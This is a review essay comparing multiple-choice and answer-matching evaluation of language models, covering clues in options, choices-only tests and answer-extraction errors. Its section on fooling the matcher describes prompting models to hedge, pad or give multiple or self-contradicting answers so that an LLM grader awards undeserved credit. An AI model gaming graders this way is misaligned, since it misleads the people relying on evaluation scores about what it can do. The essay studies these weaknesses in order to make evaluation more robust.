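Removing the options can change the order of models on a leaderboard as well as their scores. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models by multiple choice and by answer matching, using the questions that had passed their human check. Under answer matching, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, which the researchers think is because developers of commercial models train them for conversation. Replacing DeepSeek V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3 4B as the matcher made no significant difference to the order. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model got about 60%. The models tested were those available in the first half of 2025, so these results are little evidence of how far current models would drop.

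Removing the options doesn't always change the rankings, however. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to news questions from a single day, with and without options. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, regardless of which grader marked the free responses. A multiple-choice ranking may therefore be right, but a developer would need a comparison like this one to know.

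Answer matching was also cheaper than Chandak and colleagues expected, because all the models wrote less when they had no options. With options, a model usually worked out an answer first, and if that answer wasn't in the list, it tried again or went through the options one at a time. The matcher added little to the cost of the shorter responses. With DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, the total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout, which agreed best with the human marks, it could be lower.

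### Whether free response is the right yardstick

All the agreement figures use the correctness of free responses as the ground truth. A multiple-choice test instead measures whether a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is also a kind of knowledge. Someone who can't recall the name of a drug but recognises it in a list knows more than someone who can do neither, yet both would score zero on free response. A π of 0.26 shows that multiple choice is a poor substitute for free response on individual questions, but not that it is a poor test of whether a model can recognise the right answer.

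Chandak and colleagues accept part of this. In their results, Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, matched answers well enough that its marks agreed with the correct ones about as closely as multiple choice did. They therefore had to explain why evaluators shouldn't have switched to matching two years earlier. They reply that older models were poor matchers, whereas multiple choice at least reliably measured performance on multiple-choice tests. They consider that the wrong thing to measure, since users read what a model writes. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that answers open questions, but less so for a program that sorts complaints into six categories, because its job is to choose from a list.

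### Questions that need their options

Removing the options also meant discarding many questions. DeepSeek V3 first rated MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions and kept about 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. The human markers examined 800 of these and found that 493 were specific and had a single correct answer. If that sample is typical, about 28% of MMLU-Pro would be left. GPQA Diamond lost a smaller share of its questions, with 126 of 198 remaining.

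Law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, while most questions with numerical answers remained. Science and engineering therefore make up a larger share of the remaining test, and a drop in a model's score on it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of law.

Chandak and colleagues reply that leaderboards can keep the unsuitable questions and treat them as noise, because noise affects all models. They also ranked the models on the complete tests and again found changes. But Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B fell considerably on the full MMLU-Pro, though they hadn't on the checked questions. So the unsuitable questions affected some models more than others.

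The researchers also reply that test writers should write new questions with short, indisputable answers, as OpenAI's SimpleQA does, or list all the correct answers. They expect this to be easier than writing good distractors, which seems plausible for facts and calculations. They agree that it won't work for translation, summaries, proofs or computer code, where no list could cover all the good answers.

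### How strict the matcher is

A matcher's instructions specify many of the differences from the reference answer that it should accept or reject. Lelièvre and colleagues chose a very strict rule for *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, their November 2026 test of what models know about English and Kiswahili. Its short-answer items ask for one to three words, and each has one to three accepted answers. One item asks for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb and accepts "ukanusho". The judges may ignore differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, but must reject any synonym or paraphrase that isn't among the accepted answers.

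During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonyms, which were missing from the lists of accepted answers. When a Kiswahili-speaking literacy expert later reviewed the test, most of her corrections added answers that the question-writing model had missed. Each addition can raise the models' scores even though their answers haven't changed, and any synonyms still missing keep the scores too low.

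The three judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all gave the same verdict on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. None was noticeably more lenient towards models from its own developer. But this agreement doesn't show that the list of accepted answers is complete, because judges that follow the list will all reject a valid synonym that is missing from it.

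Other tests have different rules for what counts as a match. Suppose the reference is "dog" and a model writes "Labrador". The matcher that Chandak and colleagues used would accept it, and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* would reject it. *SanSi* has a separate label for answers that are broader or narrower than the reference, and gives them no credit. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) treats a more specific answer as a full match if it is consistent with the reference. The same model could have quite different scores under these four reasonable rules. The finding that rankings stay stable when the matcher changes doesn't cover differences in the rules, because those matchers all had the same instructions.

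The last of these works also addresses outdated reference answers. In one example, a simple judge marks a correct answer wrong because the reference list is old. Its method searches for evidence about the question and produces a note that the grader can consult when an answer doesn't match the list. The search never uses the answer being graded, so a confident but false answer can't steer it towards supporting evidence. This helps with old references but loses some of the simplicity of answer matching, because the grader again has to judge what is true.

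### Answers written to fool the matcher

A model that isn't sure of the answer could write several in case the matcher accepts one. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggested using stronger matchers and also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with a matcher would look suspicious.

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tried three simple tricks on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B pad their answers with extra words, give vague or multiple answers when unsure, or begin with the correct answer and then contradict it. Four models served as matchers. The tricks generally lowered the scores, but Gemma 2 2B, the smallest matcher, gave some sets of GPQA answers far higher marks than the other matchers did, sometimes full marks.

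The researchers also counted how often a vague or hedged answer scored better than the same model's ordinary answer. On GPQA, this happened on at most 9.4% of questions when the matcher had to answer yes or no, but on between 13% and 49% when it could give partial credit. These figures leave out the questions on which hedging lowered the score, but they suggest that partial credit makes a matcher easier to exploit. *SanSi* gives hedged answers no credit, while *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* gives them a quarter of a point before other adjustments.

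This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. In the example Khatore and colleagues print, the ordinary answer states that certain wavelengths are one-ninth as long as those of hydrogen, while the hedged version says only that they are shorter by "a factor related to the square of the atomic number". The hedged version doesn't offer several answers, and a matcher would naturally reject it. A stronger attempt to fool the matcher would list the three most likely numbers. The same fixed prompts also produced all the deceptive answers, whereas a developer who trained a model to score well with a particular matcher could discover what that matcher tends to accept.

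### Twelve models on medical questions

The drop in scores after removing the options can be hard to interpret, as a medical study from November 2026 shows. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 questions from three medical tests, once with four options and once without. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the free responses with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. The drop ranged from 23.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 40.0 for MedGemma 4B, a small model with extra medical training.

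The matcher seems reliable. It accepted all 3,892 responses that repeated the answer key verbatim and rejected all 482 that repeated a distractor. A veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its decisions agreed with 49 and rated the other as borderline, because the response gave DNA damage in general and the keyed answer was breaks in double-stranded DNA.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options. They are probably right, but the 31-point drop overstates how large that part is. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice average to 76.4% and the drop to about 25 points. Unlike Chandak's team, they also kept questions that depend on their options, such as a dental question that asks only for "the true statement" about a particular molar. That question comes from MedMCQA, which had the largest drop of the three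 tests, from 76.3% to 40.7%.

The models may also have reasoned less without the options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without, counting both the prompt and the answer. The options are much too short to account for that difference. Token use fell by a factor of about nine to eleven for the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B, and by less than a factor of five for every other model. Those three models also had the largest drops in accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but shorter reasoning would produce the same pattern. Rerunning the test with a similar amount of reasoning in both formats would help separate the two explanations.

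Shorter answers did make the models cheaper to run. The twelve models cost $60.60 to run on the full multiple-choice test, which had 500 more questions, and $18.85 without options. But using Claude Sonnet 5 to mark these responses and those from another part of the study cost about $105. Answer matching saves money only if the matcher is cheap, like the small ones Chandak's team recommended.

The study also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them, and the gap widened in all six pairs. Nananukul and Kejriwal infer that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. This matters to hospitals that must run a model on their own computers to protect patients' data.

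However, guessing alone could account for the wider gap. On a four-option test, correcting for chance multiplies every difference between models by 4/3, which turns 10.1 points into about 13.5. The study's supplement also notes that the gap no longer widens when models are compared by odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. With options, the larger models averaged 87.3% and the smaller ones 77.3%. These are odds of about 6.9 and 3.4, so the larger models' odds were twice as high. Without options, the averages were 57.6% and 44.2%, and the larger models' odds were only 1.7 times as high. The 44.2% still matters to a hospital that needs unaided answers, because the usual correction for guessing would have put the smaller models at about 70%.

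## What it shows when a model can pick the key without the question

Answer options contain information that can help a test-taker choose, although the usual correction for guessing assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks blindly. Researchers can measure how useful that information is by hiding the stem and asking a model to choose anyway. A model that beats chance on this choices-only test has found something in the options that points to the key. Researchers disagree about whether success without the question shows a flaw in the test or the knowledge it was meant to measure, and about how much models rely on that information when they can read the question.

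### Training a classifier on the options alone

For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the key without seeing the stem. If a test came with separate training items, they trained the model on those. Otherwise they trained it on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half.

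| Test | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone | After correction for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMMU-Pro asks about images, so the classifier was given neither the image nor the question. It picked the key 61% of the time on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were written by a language model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the key easier to spot, which would also explain why the key was easier to pick in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU.

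The GoldenSwag result is the most surprising, because GoldenSwag was designed to remove this problem from HellaSwag. It partly succeeded, since models that are simply asked to choose without the question do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But models can still find the remaining clues after training. These clues may include signs of machine writing, because a language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag but not the right ones.

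These results show that keys and distractors are separable, meaning that some rule can distinguish them more often than chance. They don't show that a model taking the test uses such a rule. The classifier learned to recognize each test's keys from many marked examples, and a model taking the test normally has no such training. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with only the MMLU-Pro options, without training it, it scored 23%, and its margin above chance was less than half that of the trained version. A model that knows the answer also doesn't need a clue. Chandak and colleagues accept that models don't always use these shortcuts when they can also read the question.

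They describe the classifier's accuracy as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question, but that accuracy includes lucky guesses. On MMLU, correcting for these guesses lowers the estimate from 39% to 19%, though a stronger classifier might find more clues.

A rough calculation shows how much such clues could matter. Suppose a model knows the answers to some MMLU items and, on the rest, does as well as the classifier instead of guessing blindly. If it scores 90%, it knows (0.90 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 84% of the answers. The usual correction for chance gives 87%. For a model that scores 60%, the estimates are 34% and 47%. So clues in the options can greatly inflate the scores of weak models but can add little to those of strong ones, unless the clues are concentrated in the items that the strong models don't know.

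### Rebuilding the missing question

Educators argue that choices-only success is a flaw. WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge* explains that if somebody who doesn't know a topic can pick the right answer, the item probably measures something else, such as test-taking skill. This argument depends on the test-taker not knowing the topic, but a language model has usually learned about it. Without the question, the model may still identify the only true statement among the options, or infer the question from what the options have in common.

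Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for such strategies in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They gave 12 models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the stem, and with and without written reasoning. All the models beat chance without the stem, and the highest such score mentioned in the paper is GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC.

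Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when models saw the full item (27 by another count in the same paper), but in only 15 when they saw just the options. With more room to reason, GPT-5 Mini reasoned at much greater length but chose only slightly more accurately. Reasoning models therefore don't seem to keep finding more clues as they think for longer.

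To learn how the models chose, one researcher read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model, and sorted the strategies into types. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. Some strategies were test-taking tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected options that were false in themselves, noticed, for example, that three of them were non-renewable resources, or guessed the question and answered it. The test-taking tricks were more common when the model chose wrongly.

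When a model guessed the question and then chose the key, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Balepur and colleagues conclude that much choices-only success comes from legitimate skills, including some that go beyond what the items were meant to test.

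But the same figures could appear if the models chose an option first and generated a question afterwards. Suppose a model picks "The changing angle from which we see its sunlit half" on the Moon item because it is the longest option, then writes a question to fit it. The question will probably be about the phases of the Moon. If the model had picked "The Earth's shadow", it might have written a question about lunar eclipses. Its guessed question would match the real one when it chose correctly and miss when it chose wrongly, even though the guess had no influence on the choice. BenchMarker's shortcut check has the same weakness, since it clears an item whenever the guessed question is right.

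Balepur and colleagues checked whether the written reasoning was informative. The models mostly kept the answers they had given without reasoning, and GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted an obvious clue, such as a duplicated option, the models mentioned it in their reasoning. The reasoning therefore fits the answers, but these checks don't show that it produced them. A model that mentions a duplicated option might not mention a slight preference for long ones. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that a model remembered an item from its training data, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

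One of their examples shows what stronger evidence would look like. An ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it picked the glass bottle instead. The model had probably been relying on the kitchen clue, since its answer changed when the clue did.

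### Reasoning with the options in view

Choices-only tests can't show what models do when they also have the question. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, by Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, addresses this by giving models the same questions in several ways. In one condition, the model saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it reasoned and answered without any options. In a third, it reasoned without options, then saw them and had to choose immediately.

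To measure how much the options helped, the researchers made an allowance for guessing. With *n* options, their measure is:

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/*n*) − accuracy without options × (*n* − 1)/*n*

The measure is the accuracy with options minus the score the model would get if it kept its correct free responses and guessed blindly on the rest. A model that scores 50% without options would score 62.5% on average on a four-option test by guessing on the questions it missed. If it scores 90%, the measure is 27.5 points.

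Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and that reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options. Guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score to about 83%, so the options could have added at most 17 points in other ways.

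"Exploitation" is a slightly unfair name for what this measures. A list of options can contain a clue to the key, but it can also show what kind of answer the question requires. If a model makes an arithmetic error and its result isn't in the list, that is a sign that it should check its work. Finding and correcting the error still requires mathematics, but the model won't have that sign when a user asks the same question without options.

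In the third condition, where models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-response scores. The extra gain appeared mainly when models could reason about the options. Raman and colleagues calculated this gain for the non-reasoning models and for Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off in the final step. They subtracted what each model could achieve from the options alone, and counted a question as solved without options if either the free response or the later choice was right. Even so, all but one model did better when they saw the options from the start, and the Qwen3 models gained the most.

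With the questions hidden, reasoning models again did better than the others. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored an average of 13 points above chance. Every model beat chance on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and all but one reasoning model scored above 80% on PIQA, which has two options per item. Most of the tests with the fewest clues began as free-response tests and had options added later.

Making distractors harder had mixed effects. When shown only the options, most of the non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, after correction for chance, but Chandak's trained classifier scored higher. This can happen because the extra distractors, all written by a model, can give a trained classifier more patterns to learn from while making the test harder to exploit for a model not trained for this task. Reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did on MMLU's.

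### When "No other option is correct" is in the list

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each item with "No other option is correct". On a four-option test, this new option replaced the key in a quarter of the items and a random distractor in the rest. A model that relies on spotting the key should do badly when the key is missing.

In the choices-only condition, the models' lead over chance shrank, and the reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, though it was right only about 25% of the time, and their reasoning suggests that many of them treated the question as a trick. Some of the lost accuracy must come from this, so the drop doesn't show that the clues were gone.

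The result is more informative when the models had the question. They first reasoned without options, then saw the altered list and could reason again. Their accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. A fall of 15 points is large, because only about a quarter of the marks were at stake on a four-option test. DeepSeek R1 70B, a reasoning model, chose the new option, which says that no other option is correct, in 58% of the cases where this was true. It did so in only 6% of the others, so it wasn't simply favouring the new option. In the remaining 42% of cases where no other option was correct, it chose a wrong one, although it had already worked on the problem without seeing any options.

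### Whether the chosen distractor reveals the mistake

Teachers often take a wrong choice as a sign of a particular misconception. The entropy question and the wider results in *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* showed that this inference is unreliable for language models.

This is compatible with the finding by Fei and colleagues that wrong choices carry a lot of information about a model's ability. Distractors can help rank models if strong and weak models tend to prefer different ones, whatever the reason. But a distractor can diagnose an error only if it is the answer that the model's own mistake leads to. That is more likely when test writers take distractors from models' wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for their maths tests, though even then a model's mistake can lead to an answer that isn't listed.

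### How much of the gap comes from marking errors

The comparison between conditions depends on how accurately the free responses were marked. Raman and colleagues marked them with a program that did not use a language model. It searched for an answer inside a box that the prompt had asked for, then for the word "answer" followed by a colon. It compared numbers directly and tried to treat anything else as a mathematical expression.

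The program could mark correct answers wrong. It rounded the reference to as many decimal places as the model had written, so if the reference was 2.88 and the model wrote the more precise 2.8814, the response failed. If 2.88 had been among the options, the same model would have scored a point by picking it, and the difference between the two scores would have counted as exploitation. The researchers kept only questions whose reference answers the program could read, but that doesn't guarantee it could read every correct response.

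They checked how often, when a model got a question right with options and wrong without them, the correct option was the one closest to the model's free response. This gives an idea of how much rounding could matter. For reasoning models, it happened about 23% of the time, so rounding probably explains less than a quarter of their extra correct answers. For Gemma 3 12B, it happened 86% of the time, so rounding or small calculation errors could account for most of the gain. Correct answers in different words, and answers that the program failed to find, would add to these shares.

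The recorded choices may also contain errors. The reported share of cases in which a model solved a question and then picked the wrong letter ranges from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. A capable model is unlikely to switch away from its own correct answer that often.

Still, marking errors can't explain the whole gap between the formats, because scores also fell considerably when Chandak et al. and Nananukul and Kejriwal marked free responses with reliable matchers. So the gap is well established, but the figure of 30 to 40 points for large models may be too high. Re-marking the stored free responses with a modern matcher would show by how much.

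### Choosing the least wrong option

A model can also choose the key without treating it as the only correct answer, as long as it scores the other options lower. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this, starting with questions from MMLU and MedMCQA that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. Correct answers to these questions should be the most trustworthy.

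They then presented each option separately and asked the model whether it was correct. They also tested the full list with the key replaced by "None of the above". The table gives the results on the MMLU items, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the key | Accepted a wrong option | Chose "None of the above" when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 27% | 60% |
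| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 34% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 32% | 24% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91% | 41% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 58% | 23% |

Llama 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options on questions it had answered correctly every time. If GPT-4o's mistakes were independent, it would accept the key and reject all three distractors on only about 37% of these questions. The model distinguishes right options from wrong ones, but its judgments are much less certain than a perfect record on the original questions would suggest.

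Part of this may be a general tendency to say yes. A model that agrees with most statements will accept nearly every key and many distractors, even if it could tell which is more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues report that models' average confidence when they wrongly accepted an option was 84% to 99% of their average confidence when they correctly accepted the key. But these averages cover only accepted options, so they reveal little about how the models judge the options they reject.

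The results with "None of the above" have several possible explanations as well. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made the same kind of change in a study of 16 models to break superficial links between questions and answers. A model that has memorised the answer to a question can't use it once that answer is removed. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, in *Wait, that’s not an option*, found that models trained to be helpful often pick an invalid option when all of them are wrong, while base models become better at refusing as they get larger. So some failures come from a tendency to follow the prompt. When Wang and colleagues added solved examples with the answer "None of the above", GPT-3.5 rose from 24% to 49%. The examples may have made it clear that this answer was allowed, or the model may have copied them.

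All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do better, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers.

Whether choosing the least wrong option is a problem depends on what the score is for. Multiple-choice tests usually tell people to pick the best answer, and ruling out alternatives is a reasonable way to do that. A doctor who has to choose among four available drugs needs that skill. But a correct answer reached this way shows only that the model ranked the key above three particular alternatives, not that it would reject one of them if a user suggested it.

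### Preferences that exist before the question

A model can score one option above another without being given the question. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, measured how often such preferences decide the answer. They scored each option with and without the question, as in the normalisation that OLMES uses. They attributed the score without the question to the options, and the change in score when the question was added to the question itself.

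Here are invented log-probabilities for the Moon item under option-likelihood scoring, in line with the earlier figures.

| Option | Without the question | With the question | Gain | Gain as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clouds | −7.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| The Earth's shadow | −9.0 | −5.2 | 3.8 | 0.42 |
| The changing angle | −25.0 | −11.0 | 14.0 | 0.56 |
| The Moon's own rotation | −12.0 | −8.0 | 4.0 | 0.33 |

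With the question, "Clouds" ranks first and "The Earth's shadow" second. "Clouds" already led by 2.0 without the question, and adding the question reduced its lead by 0.8. Because the preference came more from the options than from the question, Cho and colleagues would classify this answer as choice-sensitive.

In experiments with Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, between 20% and 40% of choices were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed all the options. Under option-likelihood scoring, between 50% and 60% were, though larger models were usually less affected. Dividing the likelihoods by length didn't help.

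Choice-sensitive answers can be correct more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with letter scoring, about 24% of the choices were choice-sensitive, and 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of its other choices. Either options that are true in themselves or stylistic clues would produce this result. Under option-likelihood scoring, only about 32% of the choice-sensitive answers were correct, which suggests that most of those preferences were for common or short phrases rather than anything related to the right answer.

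Cho and colleagues propose dividing each option's gain in log-probability by the largest gain it could have made, which is limited because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero. With this score, the model in the table chooses the changing angle. They tested the method by replacing a distractor with "Hello, everyone." Llama 3.1 8B chose this greeting on 93% of HellaSwag items under raw option-likelihood scoring, but on less than 0.2% under the new score. The method was less effective when the replacement told the model to ignore the other options and the prompt listed all of them. On MMLU, such a distractor was chosen 27% of the time with letter scoring and 10% with the new score.

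The new score removes preferences that have nothing to do with the question, but it also removes some that reflect knowledge. It also requires token probabilities. Cho and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so the 20% to 60% range shouldn't be applied to the current leading models.

### An experiment that could separate clues from knowledge

A high choices-only score doesn't prove that a model relies on clues in the options when it can also read the question, since it may be able to find those clues without needing them. A large drop in score when the options are removed doesn't prove it either, because the model may need the options to recognise answers it can't recall. An experiment to settle the dispute would let the model read the question and change a clue in the options without changing the question or the correct answer.

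Researchers could write two versions of each item, one in which a clue points to the key, for example because the key is the longest option or the odd one out, and one in which the same clue points to a distractor. They could also ask each question without options, to find out which answers the model can produce unaided. If the model chooses the key equally often in both versions, it isn't relying on that clue. If it also chooses the key on questions it couldn't answer without options, it has probably recognised the answer, which is a form of knowledge. But if its choices on those questions follow the clue from one option to another, its score on the original test includes credit for test-taking skill.

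The experiment by Zhao and colleagues with lengthened options came close to this. Lengthening a distractor instead of the key lowered the score of Qwen2.5 1.5B by almost 53 points, but that of GPT-4o by only about 6. However, their models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning models are better at choosing without the question, so the most useful next test would be to repeat the experiment with them and with subtler clues than length.

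## When a correct answer is marked wrong

Clues in the options can inflate a model's score, but a model can also lose marks it deserves. The program that records its choice may misread it, the test's author may have worded the correct option in a way to which the model assigns a low probability, or the answer key may be wrong.

### Comparing programs with human readers

Molfese and colleagues measured how often programs misread a model's choice by having people read the same responses. They gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters the questions in MMLU-Redux, an expert-reviewed version of MMLU. One prompt left the answer format open, one asked for reasoning and then an answer in a fixed format, one asked for only the fixed-format answer, and one showed five solved examples. Without seeing the answer key, four annotators recorded the chosen option in 1,000 responses, 250 for each prompt.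 They could also record that a response contained no valid answer.

The table shows how closely each method agreed with the human readers, measured by Cohen's κ.

| Method | Open format | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern search | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Letter scoring | 0.75 | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Extraction model, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
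| Extraction model, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Another human | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All the methods work well when the model writes little more than a letter. They do worse when it writes freely, which is how most people now use language models. The drop is largest for letter scoring, which can't be used at all when the model reasons first. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that when the written answer differed from the most probable letter, the written answer was less affected by changes to the question, which is a reason to trust it over the letter.

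Misreading responses can change an experiment's conclusion. With pattern search, the eight models averaged 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they gave only an answer in the fixed format, so reasoning seemed not to help. With the larger extraction model, the average was 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% without, a gain of 2.3 percentage points. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses, compared with 0.6% of the short ones.

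Pattern search can also exaggerate differences between models. When the models reasoned before answering, SmolLM2 1.7B led Llama 3.2 1B by 6.4 points with pattern search but by only 1.8 with the extraction model. Most of the 6.4-point gap came from how the two models phrased their answers.

### Extraction models that solve the question

Extraction models can make the opposite error and award a point for an answer that the tested model never gave. The two in the table are versions of xFinder, which its developers trained to find the chosen option or report that there isn't one. Molfese and colleagues gave them texts that listed the options and stated that one was correct and easy to identify, but didn't say which, so the right output was always "no valid answer".

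On MMLU-Redux, the larger xFinder nevertheless chose an option for 59% of these texts, and 68% of its choices were correct, so it was evidently answering the questions itself. The smaller one chose an option for 46% of the texts, but only 29% of its choices were correct, little better than guessing.

Both xFinder models also failed to detect most contradictions. Of 1,000 edited responses in which the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another, the larger model classified only 1.9% as invalid, and the smaller one 0.6%.

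This error probably has a modest effect on ordinary scores. The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 real responses, 29 of them from the prompt that asked for reasoning. Even if an extractor chose an option for all of these and was right 70% of the time, it would add only about 4 points to overall accuracy and 8 points to accuracy with the reasoning prompt. Real responses also seldom leave the choice as open as the artificial texts did. But the error favours models that often don't settle on an answer. Pattern search has a different bias, against models that state their answers in unusual words.

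### The same model at 77% and 21%

Some recording errors affect almost every item. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and recorded its answers in four ways. When the model wrote its answer and a program extracted the letter, it scored 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Comparing the probabilities of the options in a plain-text prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. Comparing the probabilities of the option letters in a chat-format prompt gave 21.1%.

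A prompt in chat format marks where the model's reply begins, and letter scoring depends on that reply starting with the answer letter. But a chat model may start with "The" or with a marker that opens its reasoning. The program then compares the probabilities of four letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point, and their ranking may have nothing to do with the model's answer. Random guessing would give a score as low as 21.1% in only about one in 400 such tests, so a preference for certain letters, unrelated to the questions, probably contributed to the result.

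The gap between letter scoring in chat format and extracting a written answer varies by model, so no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. Verma didn't isolate the reason for these differences. Reading a few dozen responses before a full run would show whether a model's replies start with a letter.

A limit on response length can be just as damaging. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the maths problems in GSM8K, which have no answer options, and changed only the number of tokens it could write. It scored 93.2% with 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with 256, because the lower limit cut off 59% of the responses. With reasoning mode on and a limit of 256, it scored 8.4%. It typically used all 256 tokens on reasoning and wrote no answer.

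### When a format failure should count as an error

Two multilingual tests show that it is hard to decide fairly when a model should lose a mark for not following the format, even if following it is a useful skill.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 tests. Its prompts told models to put the final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. Models got no mark when the scoring program couldn't extract an answer, which happened with 98.0% of Gemma 3 4B's responses in Korean but only 13.3% of those in English. The researchers took this as a sign that the model followed instructions less well in Korean, which is reasonable, since the instruction was the same in both languages.

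But when the researchers improved the program's rules for finding unboxed answers in Korean, Gemma's failure rate fell to 1.1%, so most of the failures had been readable answers without a box. (Another table in the same paper still has 43% of Gemma's Korean responses unread after a search for such answers, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

After rescoring, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This is reassuring about the test as a whole but not about the scoring of Gemma, which accounted for most of the change, because a correlation across many models can stay high even when one of them has lost nearly all its marks.

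*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) used over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. Models could reason freely but had to put the letter of their answer between two answer tags. Romanou and colleagues call following such a format a minimal requirement for a useful model, and their original scoring program gave no credit to a response without a proper tag. After studying the models' responses, they added a lenient version that also accepts a letter followed by other text inside the tags, a letter without tags, and phrases such as "the answer is C".

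The lenient version suits their test better because they want to separate knowledge of a region from ability in its language, and misplaced tags are not evidence of either.

A fair rule is to ask whether a competent reader who doesn't know the key could tell which option the model chose. If so, the program should record that option. The 58 responses that failed this test in the study by Molfese and colleagues show what remains:

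| Why the readers found no valid answer | Responses |
| --- | --- |
| The response contradicted itself | 23 |
| It reached the 512-token limit | 15 |
| It was irrelevant or matched none of the options | 12 |
| The model declined to answer | 6 |
| The letter and the text belonged to different options | 2 |

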